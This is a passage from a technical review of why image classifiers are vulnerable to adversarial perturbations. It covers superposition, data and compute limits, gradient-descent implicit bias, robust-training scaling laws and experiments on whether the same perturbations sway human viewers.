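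The toy task also offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks, which the dimpled manifold model did not explain. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Whether training leads to the same arrangement depends on the data. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to fit seven classes into two dimensions. When evidence for the different classes occurred independently, the arrangements varied from run to run and only 5% of attacks transferred. When evidence occurred in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When neighbouring classes in a ring tended to occur together, almost every run produced the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

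### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a bottleneck just before the final readout. On CIFAR-10, a two-dimensional bottleneck forces the ten class directions to overlap. For each successful attack, they used the gradient to estimate how far the perturbation shifted the scores of the eight classes other than the true class and the newly predicted one. They then correlated these shifts with the shifts that the overlaps predict. They repeated the test on a convolutional ResNet-50. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

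| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap, transformer | Correlation, transformer | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy, transformer | Accuracy under PGD, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations fall as the bottleneck widens, as the theory predicts, but geometry alone explains part of the fall. Every perturbation changes the class scores by moving the activations in the bottleneck, and in two dimensions there are few ways to move that favour one class over another. If the class directions were spread evenly, random movements that favoured the new class over the true one would give an average correlation of roughly 0.6 in two dimensions, but only about 0.25 in ten. The measured 0.89 is above chance,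 but by less than it would be if chance were zero.

The last column is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between class directions to a fifth, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of clean accuracy, it fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% over the same range. But removing most of the overlap did little to protect the transformer, so its weakness must come mostly from somewhere else, perhaps from superposition in earlier layers.

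Weight decay, a standard part of training that penalizes large weights, can produce a similar bottleneck in a transformer without an added one, because it tends to confine activations to fewer directions. As Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This supports the theory's account of which perturbations attacks find, but it doesn't show that the networks became easier to fool.

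Transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 developed similar overlaps from run to run, with cats placed closer to dogs, for example. A transformer pretrained on millions of other images and then adapted to CIFAR-10 classified almost perfectly. Its class directions were instead about equally spaced, and their order varied between runs. If the arrangement of the final layer governs transfer, perturbations should transfer poorly between networks pretrained and adapted this way.

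Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. The toy task supports the claim that it is sufficient. A linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s shows that it isn't necessary, because the classifier uses only one direction, and so has no superposition, but small perturbations still fool it. A network can also be fragile without overlapping class directions. ResNet-18's last layer has 512 dimensions, which is too few to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own orthogonal direction but more than enough for CIFAR-10's ten, and ordinary networks are easy to fool on both datasets.

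Nobody knows how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in a realistic convolutional network. The ResNet-50 experiment is the closest to a controlled test. It changes the overlap between classes while clean accuracy stays between 94.5% and 97.2%. But it controls overlap only in the last step of the network, and it reports correlations rather than accuracy under attack. Nobody has yet controlled superposition in the hidden layers of such a network and then measured the network's robustness.

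### A rival to fragile patterns or their mechanism

Gorton and Lewis's title contradicts that of Ilyas and colleagues, but the two explanations begin with different sources of fragility. In the example with ten thousand weak pixels, the fragility comes from the data, because any accurate classifier has to rely on faint evidence. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, all the evidence is robust and becomes fragile only when the network compresses it. They therefore say that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with.

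Interference alone does not easily explain the network that learned from mislabelled images. If a second network were trained on inputs from class A that had a little added evidence for C and the label B, it would learn that evidence for C indicates B, which is false for ordinary inputs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that real perturbations combine many useful features that interfere with one another, so a second network can learn something true from them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and it makes the explanation depend on useful patterns again.

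The two accounts make more sense as parts of one explanation. The data would determine which patterns are available, and superposition would determine how strongly each pattern affects scores it has nothing to do with. A perturbation should transfer when the data force different networks into the same arrangement, but it might fool only the network it was built for, as Nakkiran's did, when the arrangement is arbitrary. This may also explain part of the accuracy lost in adversarial training, since a network that reduces interference by packing in fewer features has less evidence to use. Researchers could test the combined explanation by checking whether perturbations like Nakkiran's exploit overlaps found in the attacked network but not in other networks of the same design.

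### Whether neurons are as mixed as they seemed

Part of the case for superposition in real networks came from neurons that respond to unrelated things. The best-known one, in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had helped find some of this evidence in InceptionV1, a convolutional network for ImageNet, but argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026 that researchers had misread it.

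People could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several, rather than combining unrelated concepts as the superposition hypothesis predicts. Cammarata also re-examined a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, and found that no later neuron uses the combination. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one concept and two.

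Other recent findings concern language models, so they bear on image classifiers only indirectly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the directions found by sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. In about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But a model may need many neurons even if each one is easy to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about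 twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

Mixed neurons are also different from superposition, as Chan (2024) points out in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Two features can share two neurons and still have perpendicular directions, if those directions run diagonally between the neurons. The neurons then look mixed, but the features don't interfere with each other. This may be the case in AlexNet. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components describe AlexNet's activations better than neurons do. Principal components are perpendicular, so this result shows that AlexNet spreads information across neurons, but not that it packs in more features than it has dimensions.

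Conversely, a neuron that appears to detect only one feature can still contribute to an attack. Researchers usually judge a neuron by the images that activate it strongly, whereas an attacker adds up effects too weak to show in those images. The neuron may respond faintly to hundreds of other patterns, and the next layer sums the outputs of many neurons. Cammarata's results therefore don't rule out harmful interference in convolutional networks. But they remove some of the best-known evidence for widespread superposition there, and they make Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result harder to interpret, because a sparse autoencoder's error measures superposition only if the layer contains more features than dimensions.

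Cammarata's retrained networks would make a good test of this explanation, since they have the same size and training data as the original InceptionV1 but their neurons are much easier to interpret. If PGD fools them just as easily, the original's hard-to-interpret neurons did not make it vulnerable. If they are much harder to fool, further experiments would need to determine whether the cause is less interference or some other effect of the new architecture.

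## The explanation from limits of data, computation and training

People still recognize most attacked photographs, so a robust way of classifying them seems to exist, but ordinary training does not find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list three possible reasons. Learning a robust classifier may take too much data, it may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. (Their remaining possibility, that no robust classifier exists, is the one the inevitability theorems address.)

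### Too little data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed that a training set can be large enough to learn an accurate classifier but too small to learn a robust one. In their model, an image with $d$ pixels and label $y=\pm1$ is

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma n,$$

where $\theta^*$ is a fixed pattern of length $\sqrt d$ and $n$ is standard normal noise. The learner has to work out the pattern. If σ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, a single labelled image is enough for 99% accuracy. The learner simply multiplies the image by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

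Robust accuracy requires more images. For an ℓ∞ budget ε up to 1/4, averaging a number of images proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ gives 99% robust accuracy. With the noise at its upper limit, no learning algorithm can do much better than chance under attack if it has fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ images.

In an example with 10,000 pixels, a pattern of +1s and −1s, and σ = 5, the weights learned from one image are the true pattern plus noise five times as large. On a new image, the pattern adds 10,000 to the score for the correct class. The noise typically shifts the score by only about 2,550, because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel, so the classifier is almost always right.

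An attacker can make the errors in the weights add up instead. The weights have an average absolute value of about 4.07, so moving every pixel by 0.4 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.4 × 4.07, or about 16,300. The classifier then misclassifies about 99% of the attacked images. Averaging 25 training images shrinks the noise in the weights from 5 to 1, so the same attack lowers the score by only 4,700, which almost never changes the answer.

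Unlike in the earlier model with ten thousand weak pixels, the best possible weights here are robust, and the fragility comes from errors in estimating them. This resembles boundary tilting, with the estimation errors in place of the unneeded weights.

The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every pixel is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more images to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each pixel to +1 or −1 needs only one image, because rounding erases any perturbation smaller than 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST.

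Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed clear signs of a shortage of training data. An adversarially trained network classified every training image correctly, even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so it failed to generalize mostly on attacked images.

### How large the shortage can be

For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt d$ is only about 55. Bubeck and colleagues argue that the amount of data is unlikely to be the main obstacle. They prove that if a robust classifier is among $N$ candidates, the number of images needed to find a good one grows only with the logarithm of $N$. Each extra image makes it less likely that a bad candidate still looks good, so doubling the number of candidates requires only a fixed number of extra images. Schmidt's model amounts to about $2^d$ candidates, so on the order of $d$ images are enough.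 But this method compares every candidate, which would take time exponential in $d$.

Two papers from 2026 strengthen this result. They measure the flexibility of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension $v$, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves that if the family contains a perfectly robust classifier, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows only in proportion to $v$, whatever perturbations the attacker uses. The best earlier bound could grow exponentially with $v$. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proves the same result and gives the best possible rate for families with no perfectly robust member. Robust learning therefore needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up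 to a constant factor, in the worst case over all data distributions.

This does not contradict Schmidt's theorem. Linear classifiers on $d$ pixels have a VC dimension of about $d$, so in the worst case even ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to $d$. On Schmidt's Gaussian data, ordinary learning needs unusually few examples, and even robust learning needs only about $\sqrt d$.

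Both proofs use bagging, which trains many classifiers on random samples of the training set and takes a majority vote. The vote matters because a single adversarially trained classifier can fail no matter how much data it has, even if training perfectly minimizes its errors on attacked images. Each classifier may have a weak spot near a new image, but the weak spots are in different places, so any one perturbation fools only a few classifiers and the others outvote them.

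Learning from less data can require much more computation. Montasser proved that for some families, a learner that uses adversarial training as its basic tool needs at least $2^{v+1}-1$ training runs, even with unlimited data. For many natural families the number is much smaller. The theorems are also of little use for estimating how many photographs a real network needs, since the VC dimension of a network with millions of weights can far exceed CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting of this kind would improve adversarial training in practice.

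### Too much computation

Bubeck and colleagues also constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples is enough to identify it, yet finding it takes exponentially long for a broad class of algorithms. They hide the robust evidence as follows:

1. Draw points from a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions.
2. Choose a few directions at random. Along these directions only, replace the normal distribution with two well-separated distributions, one for each class.
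3. Design the two distributions so that their averages, variances and many higher moments match those of a normal distribution.

A classifier that uses the hidden directions can tell the classes apart robustly. A learner that relies on statistics of the data detects almost nothing unusual unless it happens to measure along those directions. The data also contain a fragile signal that a simple linear classifier can learn quickly, so an efficient learner can become accurate without becoming robust.

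The proof assumes that the learner uses only statistical queries, each of which returns the average of any chosen function over the data, with a small error. Gradient descent fits this assumption because a gradient is an average over examples. Even if the errors are exponentially small, the learner needs exponentially many queries. Nearest-neighbour classifiers don't use statistical queries, but Bubeck's team believes, though it cannot prove, that they would fail too.

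Later work replaced this restriction with assumptions from cryptography. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, built a hard task whose robust classifier can tolerate perturbations about as large as the examples. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, built other tasks from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. They also gave tasks for which no efficient robust classifier exists, although one with unlimited computing power does.

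These theorems show that computation could be the obstacle, but none shows that the robust evidence in photographs is hidden in this way. Adversarial training, a form of gradient descent, can find much of that evidence, since it produces CIFAR-10 networks that resist most attacks within the usual perturbation budget. Human vision suggests that an efficient robust classifier exists, but not that one is easy to learn from labelled pictures.

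### A fragile solution when a robust one fits equally well

Even with enough data and computing power, a network can become fragile because of which solution gradient descent finds among those that fit the data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proved this for two-layer ReLU networks. The data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular, so the classes are far apart.

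They studied gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. An earlier theorem says that once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{for every training example},$$

where $N_\theta$ is the network's output. In effect, training favours small weights that still classify every example correctly by a fixed margin. Frei's team showed that, on their data, every stationary point is accurate on new examples but fragile.

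When each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ can fool such a network. Another two-layer network, with one neuron per cluster, is equally accurate and withstands perturbations of length $\sqrt d/8$. Making the trained network wider doesn't make it more robust. Apart from its sign, the same perturbation works on almost every input and against every network that training might reach, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between such networks.

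Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, identified what the fragile network learns, and illustrated it with five clusters. To put numbers on their illustration, place the centres at a distance of 10 along five perpendicular axes and ignore the noise within clusters. Clusters 1 to 3 are positive, and clusters 4 and 5 are negative. An averaging network has one neuron for each class:

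$$f(x)=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2+x_3)-\max(0,\,x_4+x_5).$$

The score at the centre of cluster 1 is 10. An attacker can reduce it to 4 − 4 = 0, the boundary between the classes, by lowering each of the first three coordinates by 2 and raising each of the last two by 2. The length of this perturbation is $2\sqrt5$, or about 4.5.

The robust alternative has a separate neuron for each cluster and ignores any coordinate below 5. To get a wrong answer, the attacker has to lower $x_1$ to 5 and raise $x_4$ or $x_5$ just past 5, a perturbation of length about 7.1. The difference in robustness between the two networks grows with the number of clusters. With 100 clusters divided equally between the classes, a perturbation of length 1 moves an input to the averaging network's decision boundary, while the robust network still withstands any perturbation shorter than about 7.1.

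The averaging network also needs much smaller weights than the robust one. If we scale both five-cluster networks so that every centre scores +1 or −1, the averaging network's squared weights can add up to as little as 0.63, while the robust network's, including its thresholds, add up to at least 10.2. This makes it plausible that training favours averaging, although gradient flow is guaranteed to reach only a stationary point, which may not have the smallest possible weights.

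Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent with finite steps leads to averaging when the starting weights are small. The theorem requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that would be about ten billion dimensions if the unspecified constant were one. Averaging doesn't seem to require that many, since it also occurred in their simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

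Finer labels can prevent it. When the network was trained to predict the cluster instead of just the class, gradient descent provably matched each neuron to a single cluster, and the resulting two-class classifier was as robust as possible up to a constant factor. To test this on photographs, the team merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five. ResNet-18 networks trained with the ten original labels resisted attacks on the two-group task better than those trained with only two labels. But ordinary ten-class networks still have almost no accuracy under standard attacks, so either finer labels can solve only part of the problem or they would have to be much finer than these ten.

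Whether gradient descent favours fragile solutions also depends on the activation function. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced ReLU with a version that raises each neuron's response to a power and rescales it, which weakens responses to inputs that point in a different direction from the neuron's weights. They argue, partly by proof and partly by conjecture, that training then matches each neuron to one cluster of the data. Their shallow networks with this activation were also much more robust than ReLU networks on real datasets.

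Even when gradient descent converges to a robust solution, it may do so very slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies two neurons trained on two points, at −1 and +1. The most robust boundary is at 0, but the learned boundary's distance from 0 almost always shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

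### What remains unproved for deep convolutional networks

Only one of the two parts of Frei and colleagues' argument has so far been extended to deep networks. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proved that gradient descent also approaches stationary points of a margin problem in a broad class of deep networks, including some with the residual connections used in ResNets. Nobody has proved that these stationary points are fragile. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), a forerunner of Frei's work, lists deeper networks and other training methods as open questions.

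The theorems also assume that the data form nearly perpendicular clusters, which photographs of dogs and cats do not obviously do. A convolutional network's neurons respond to small patches before they respond to whole images, and although averaging might happen among the patterns in its later layers, that is still a conjecture. Because the theorems concern ordinary training, they could explain why an undefended network is fragile, but not why adversarial training, which directly penalizes fragile solutions, still leaves so many errors.

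### How far more data and computing power help

If adversarial training lacks data, more images should raise robust accuracy, and they do. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images generated by a newer diffusion model. With perturbations of up to 8/255, robust accuracy rose to 70.69% on CIFAR-10, 4.58 percentage points above the previous record, and by 8.03 points on CIFAR-100.

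Bartoldson and colleagues measured how the benefit depends on scale. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, then fitted the formula

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta},$$

where $L$ is a loss that combines errors on clean and attacked images, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. In the full version, $E$ and $B$ also depend on the quality of the generated images.

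The formula implied that earlier researchers had used networks too large for the amount of data. A network with 79 million weights then reached 71.59%, beating the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights, with the same amount of training compute. Scaling up further gave the 73.71% record.

The same formula predicts that further progress will require enormous amounts of computation. Training the record network took over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Matching people would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. Robust accuracy would then level off near 90%. These figures are rough, because they extend the trend across about nine orders of magnitude and come from one family of convolutional networks trained in one way.

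The human trial by Bartoldson's team suggests that the ceiling comes mostly from attacked images that no longer fit their labels. The three viewers' average accuracy was 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling, assuming that people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right. When the team removed the images that no longer fit their labels, the network's score rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The remaining 17-point gap is a real shortcoming of the network. The human figures may be somewhat too high, because the attacks targeted the network rather than the viewers.

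These results support the data-shortage explanation only in a limited sense. Wang's team used no outside photographs, so the generated images contained no information beyond what was in CIFAR-10's original training set. A learner that made better use of the original photographs could in principle have gained as much robustness from them. At least part of the problem therefore seems to be that adversarial training uses its data inefficiently, which fits the 2026 proofs that a single round of it can fail where a vote among many classifiers succeeds. The trend does not show that robust classification of photographs is computationally intractable, but improving it by scale alone already requires an impractical amount of computation.

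## Whether people respond to the same perturbations

Several of the explanations assume that the patterns in an adversarial perturbation mean nothing to people. Ilyas and colleagues describe patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. The causal account has to explain why the same perturbations don't fool people, who also infer objects from images. Since 2018, researchers have tested the assumption by asking people to classify perturbed photographs.

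### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues relied on transfer in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), because an attacker can't compute gradients through a person's brain. They built each perturbation to fool ten convolutional networks at once. Some of the networks had an extra first layer that imitated the eye by blurring the image away from the centre of gaze. The ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation was 32/255, eight times the usual one for ImageNet. People could see the perturbation, but without a time limit they generally still recognized the object.

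The 38 participants saw each photograph for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of black-and-white noise. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog, or spider and snake. Such a short view leaves little time for feedback between brain areas, which makes human vision more like a feed-forward network. The short view also causes some errors on clean photographs, so a small additional effect is easier to detect.

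People made more mistakes on attacked photographs than on clean ones, but any visible noise might cause that. As a control, the team flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped version has the same size and similar statistics, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the real attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. In a later analysis of the same data, people's error rate was also 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real perturbation than with the flipped one (95% confidence interval; Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*).

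In another control, both answer choices were wrong, and the perturbation budget was slightly larger, at 40/255. For example, a participant choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". For all three pairs of classes, people chose the class the perturbation targeted more than half the time. A perturbation that only made the picture harder to see would not have led people to favour one wrong answer over the other.

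Part of the effect on accuracy may still come from large perturbations covering up parts of the image that distinguish cats from dogs. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell the two animals apart, the error rate was 13.5% with the real perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one.

These results fit the prediction, implied by Kilbertus and colleagues, that people are easier to fool when they have no time to check their first guess. But a short view also weakens the evidence for the true class, so a faint pattern could change people's answers even if the lack of checking played no part. Elsayed and colleagues point out that people who aren't rushed may be vulnerable to other perturbations, which attacks on feed-forward networks don't find.

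### Small biases in unhurried choices

Veerabadran's team avoided both short viewing times and large perturbations. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked and asked which copy looked more like a given class. Both copies showed the same object, so people couldn't choose between them based on the object alone. The ℓ∞ budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. The table shows the three versions of the task, with 95% confidence intervals for the average over all budgets.

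| Participants | First copy | Second copy | Question | Choices that matched the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat, perturbed to look more like a cat to networks | The same cat, perturbed to look less like one | Which is more like a cat? | 53–55% |
| 396 | An omelette, perturbed towards "cat" | The same omelette with the perturbation mirrored | Which is more like a cat? | 55–57% |
| 389 | An omelette, perturbed towards "cat" | The same omelette, perturbed towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat (or a truck)? | 55–57% |

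Each version makes up for a weakness in another. In the first, a perturbation might make the cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. In the second, people might choose whichever copy looks more distorted. In the third, people's choices between the same two pictures depended on the question, so a fixed preference for one copy cannot explain them. But asking which omelette looks more like a cat is strange, and participants may have interpreted the question in different ways.

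The bias was reliable even at a budget of 2/255, where people in the third version chose the option that matched the attack 52% of the time. A network not used to build the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. If a person or network follows the perturbation on a share $q$ of the trials and guesses on the rest, the expected rate is $0.5+q/2$. Under this assumption, people followed the perturbation on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

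A bias of this size affects which of two nearly identical pictures people prefer, but this is very different from confidently calling the omelette a cat. When people classified single attacked images, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255, so the perturbation hardly affects what they think the picture shows.

This is evidence that some of the patterns in the fragile-patterns account are meaningful to people too. The evidence doesn't cover all of them, because the team built the perturbations with six networks and made them withstand rotation, shifting and resizing. That method favours patterns that many networks share over quirks of a single network, such as those Nakkiran's attack exploits.

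People may also respond mainly to the parts of a perturbation that have visible structure. When 396 people compared perturbations directly at 16/255, they tended to prefer those built with vision transformers to those built with convolutional networks. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and this difference correlated weakly with people's choices (0.16). This fits Springer and colleagues' proposal that many fragile features respond to small parts of visible patterns.

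The design of such experiments matters a great deal, as an earlier dispute shows. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could predict the labels machines give to images such as television static and collages of object parts. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak and seemed to reflect educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell almost to chance after the researchers controlled for the choice of images and possible answers.

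### Perturbations built with adversarially trained networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo reported much larger effects on people. They showed each picture for 200 milliseconds to 119 people recruited online, who chose among nine classes, including dog, bird and insect. The perturbations came from ResNet-50 networks, one trained in the ordinary way and the others adversarially.

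Most of the results concern an ℓ2 budget of 30. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, that changes each value by about 20/255. This budget is about five times the ℓ2 length of the largest perturbation allowed by the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value, but much less than the typical ℓ2 distance of 130 between two photographs.

At this budget, perturbations from the ordinary network had little effect on people. Perturbations from a network trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 3 led people to choose something other than the original class about 90% of the time. When perturbations were designed to produce a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target class, within the same budget, had almost no effect. The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the conference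 version of the study, reports that random noise of the same length raised the error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%.

At a slightly smaller budget of 20, the effect was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so these errors don't depend on a brief glance. The attack also worked on snapshots from the internet and social media, where people chose the target class 55% of the time.

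Most of these pictures are probably not adversarial examples in the strict sense. If nearly everyone stops seeing a dog in a picture, there is little reason to keep labelling it a dog. The same problem appeared in Bartoldson's human trial at 8/255. The study therefore shows how close a photograph is to one that people would put in another class. It is not strong evidence that people misperceive the pictures, and a classifier that checked its answers against a model of how images arise might well give the same answers as people.

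The result matters more for the explanation based on oversized class regions. The regions that people assign to other classes also come fairly close to most photographs, so closeness alone can't explain how networks differ from people. Networks respond to smaller perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack on an ImageNet photograph changed each value by no more than the smallest bit, a perturbation of length at most 1.5 at this image size. Even the robust ResNet-50 was more sensitive than people, who needed perturbations about twice as large for the same effect.

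The weak effect of the ordinary network's perturbations may be consistent with the biases that Veerabadran's team measured. A bias of a few percentage points between two similar pictures could easily disappear when people choose among nine classes and can still clearly see the original object.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) suggests that boundaries also differ from person to person. The study used images near networks' decision boundaries to steer people's choices. Networks adapted to an individual with a small set of that person's data steered their choices more reliably than a general network did.

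### Why robust networks have recognizable gradients

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks probably affect people more because these networks' gradients point towards changes that people can recognize. Changing a picture along the gradient that raises a class score usually gives a grainy version of the picture in an ordinary convolutional network. In an adversarially trained network, it gives a picture that looks like the chosen class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same property in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the predictions.

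The link also works in the other direction. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found that training networks directly to have recognizable gradients made them more robust to attack.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that starts, like the dimpled manifold model, from the idea that natural images lie on a thin sheet in pixel space. For small random noise $u$, a network's output changes by about $\nabla f\cdot u$. If $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the noise that leads off the sheet, then

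$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\approx\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2},$$

where $\nabla_{\text{off}}f$ is the part of the gradient that points off the sheet. A network that mostly ignores changes off the sheet must therefore have a gradient that lies mostly along it. Following such a gradient leads, at least for a short distance, towards other natural-looking images.

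Robust training penalizes sensitivity in every direction, but it favours sensitivity along the sheet because only that sensitivity is needed for accuracy on natural images. In the two-pixel encoder from the discussion of generative classifiers, $\hat s=x_1+1000\,x_2$, all natural images have $x_2=0$. Reducing the weight of 1,000 to zero therefore removes almost all the sensitivity without changing any answer on a natural image, whereas reducing the weight on $x_1$ would lose information about $s$.

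Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training ResNet-18 networks with three robust training methods at increasing strengths. At first, the networks became less sensitive to changes off the sheet, while their sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. With stronger training, both kinds of sensitivity fell, and so did accuracy. The networks' gradients looked most like those of a diffusion model at intermediate strengths. The evidence is indirect because the team estimated the sheet with an autoencoder and measured the resemblance with a metric based on AlexNet, not with human viewers. They also haven't proved that robust training of deep networks must produce this pattern.

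Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain why these gradients are also close to zero for most pixels. Training against ℓ∞ attacks in effect penalizes the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which tends to push many of them to zero. They prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks, in a limit where the data and the number of neurons go to infinity and the attack budget goes to zero. The result doesn't explain why the rest of the gradient often traces the object.

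### What recognizable gradients suggest about features

If Srinivas and colleagues are right, robust training first removes sensitivity that doesn't help on natural images, like the tilt in Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) supports this. Networks trained against weak attacks already had recognizable gradients, and their test accuracy was similar to that of ordinary networks. Recognizable gradients therefore don't prove that a network has stopped using useful fragile patterns. The fixed-target experiment still shows that ordinary perturbations contain some useful patterns, and stronger adversarial training may remove those later and reduce accuracy.

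Robust networks also seem to concentrate more on the object. Srinivas and colleagues added a letter "A" to MNIST images, where it gave no information about the digit. Compared with an ordinary network, a robust one was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. Moayeri and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds is compatible with this result, because those backgrounds did help predict the label. For the causal account, the MNIST result shows that robust networks can learn to ignore an irrelevant part of an image, but not that they recover the causes that produced the image.

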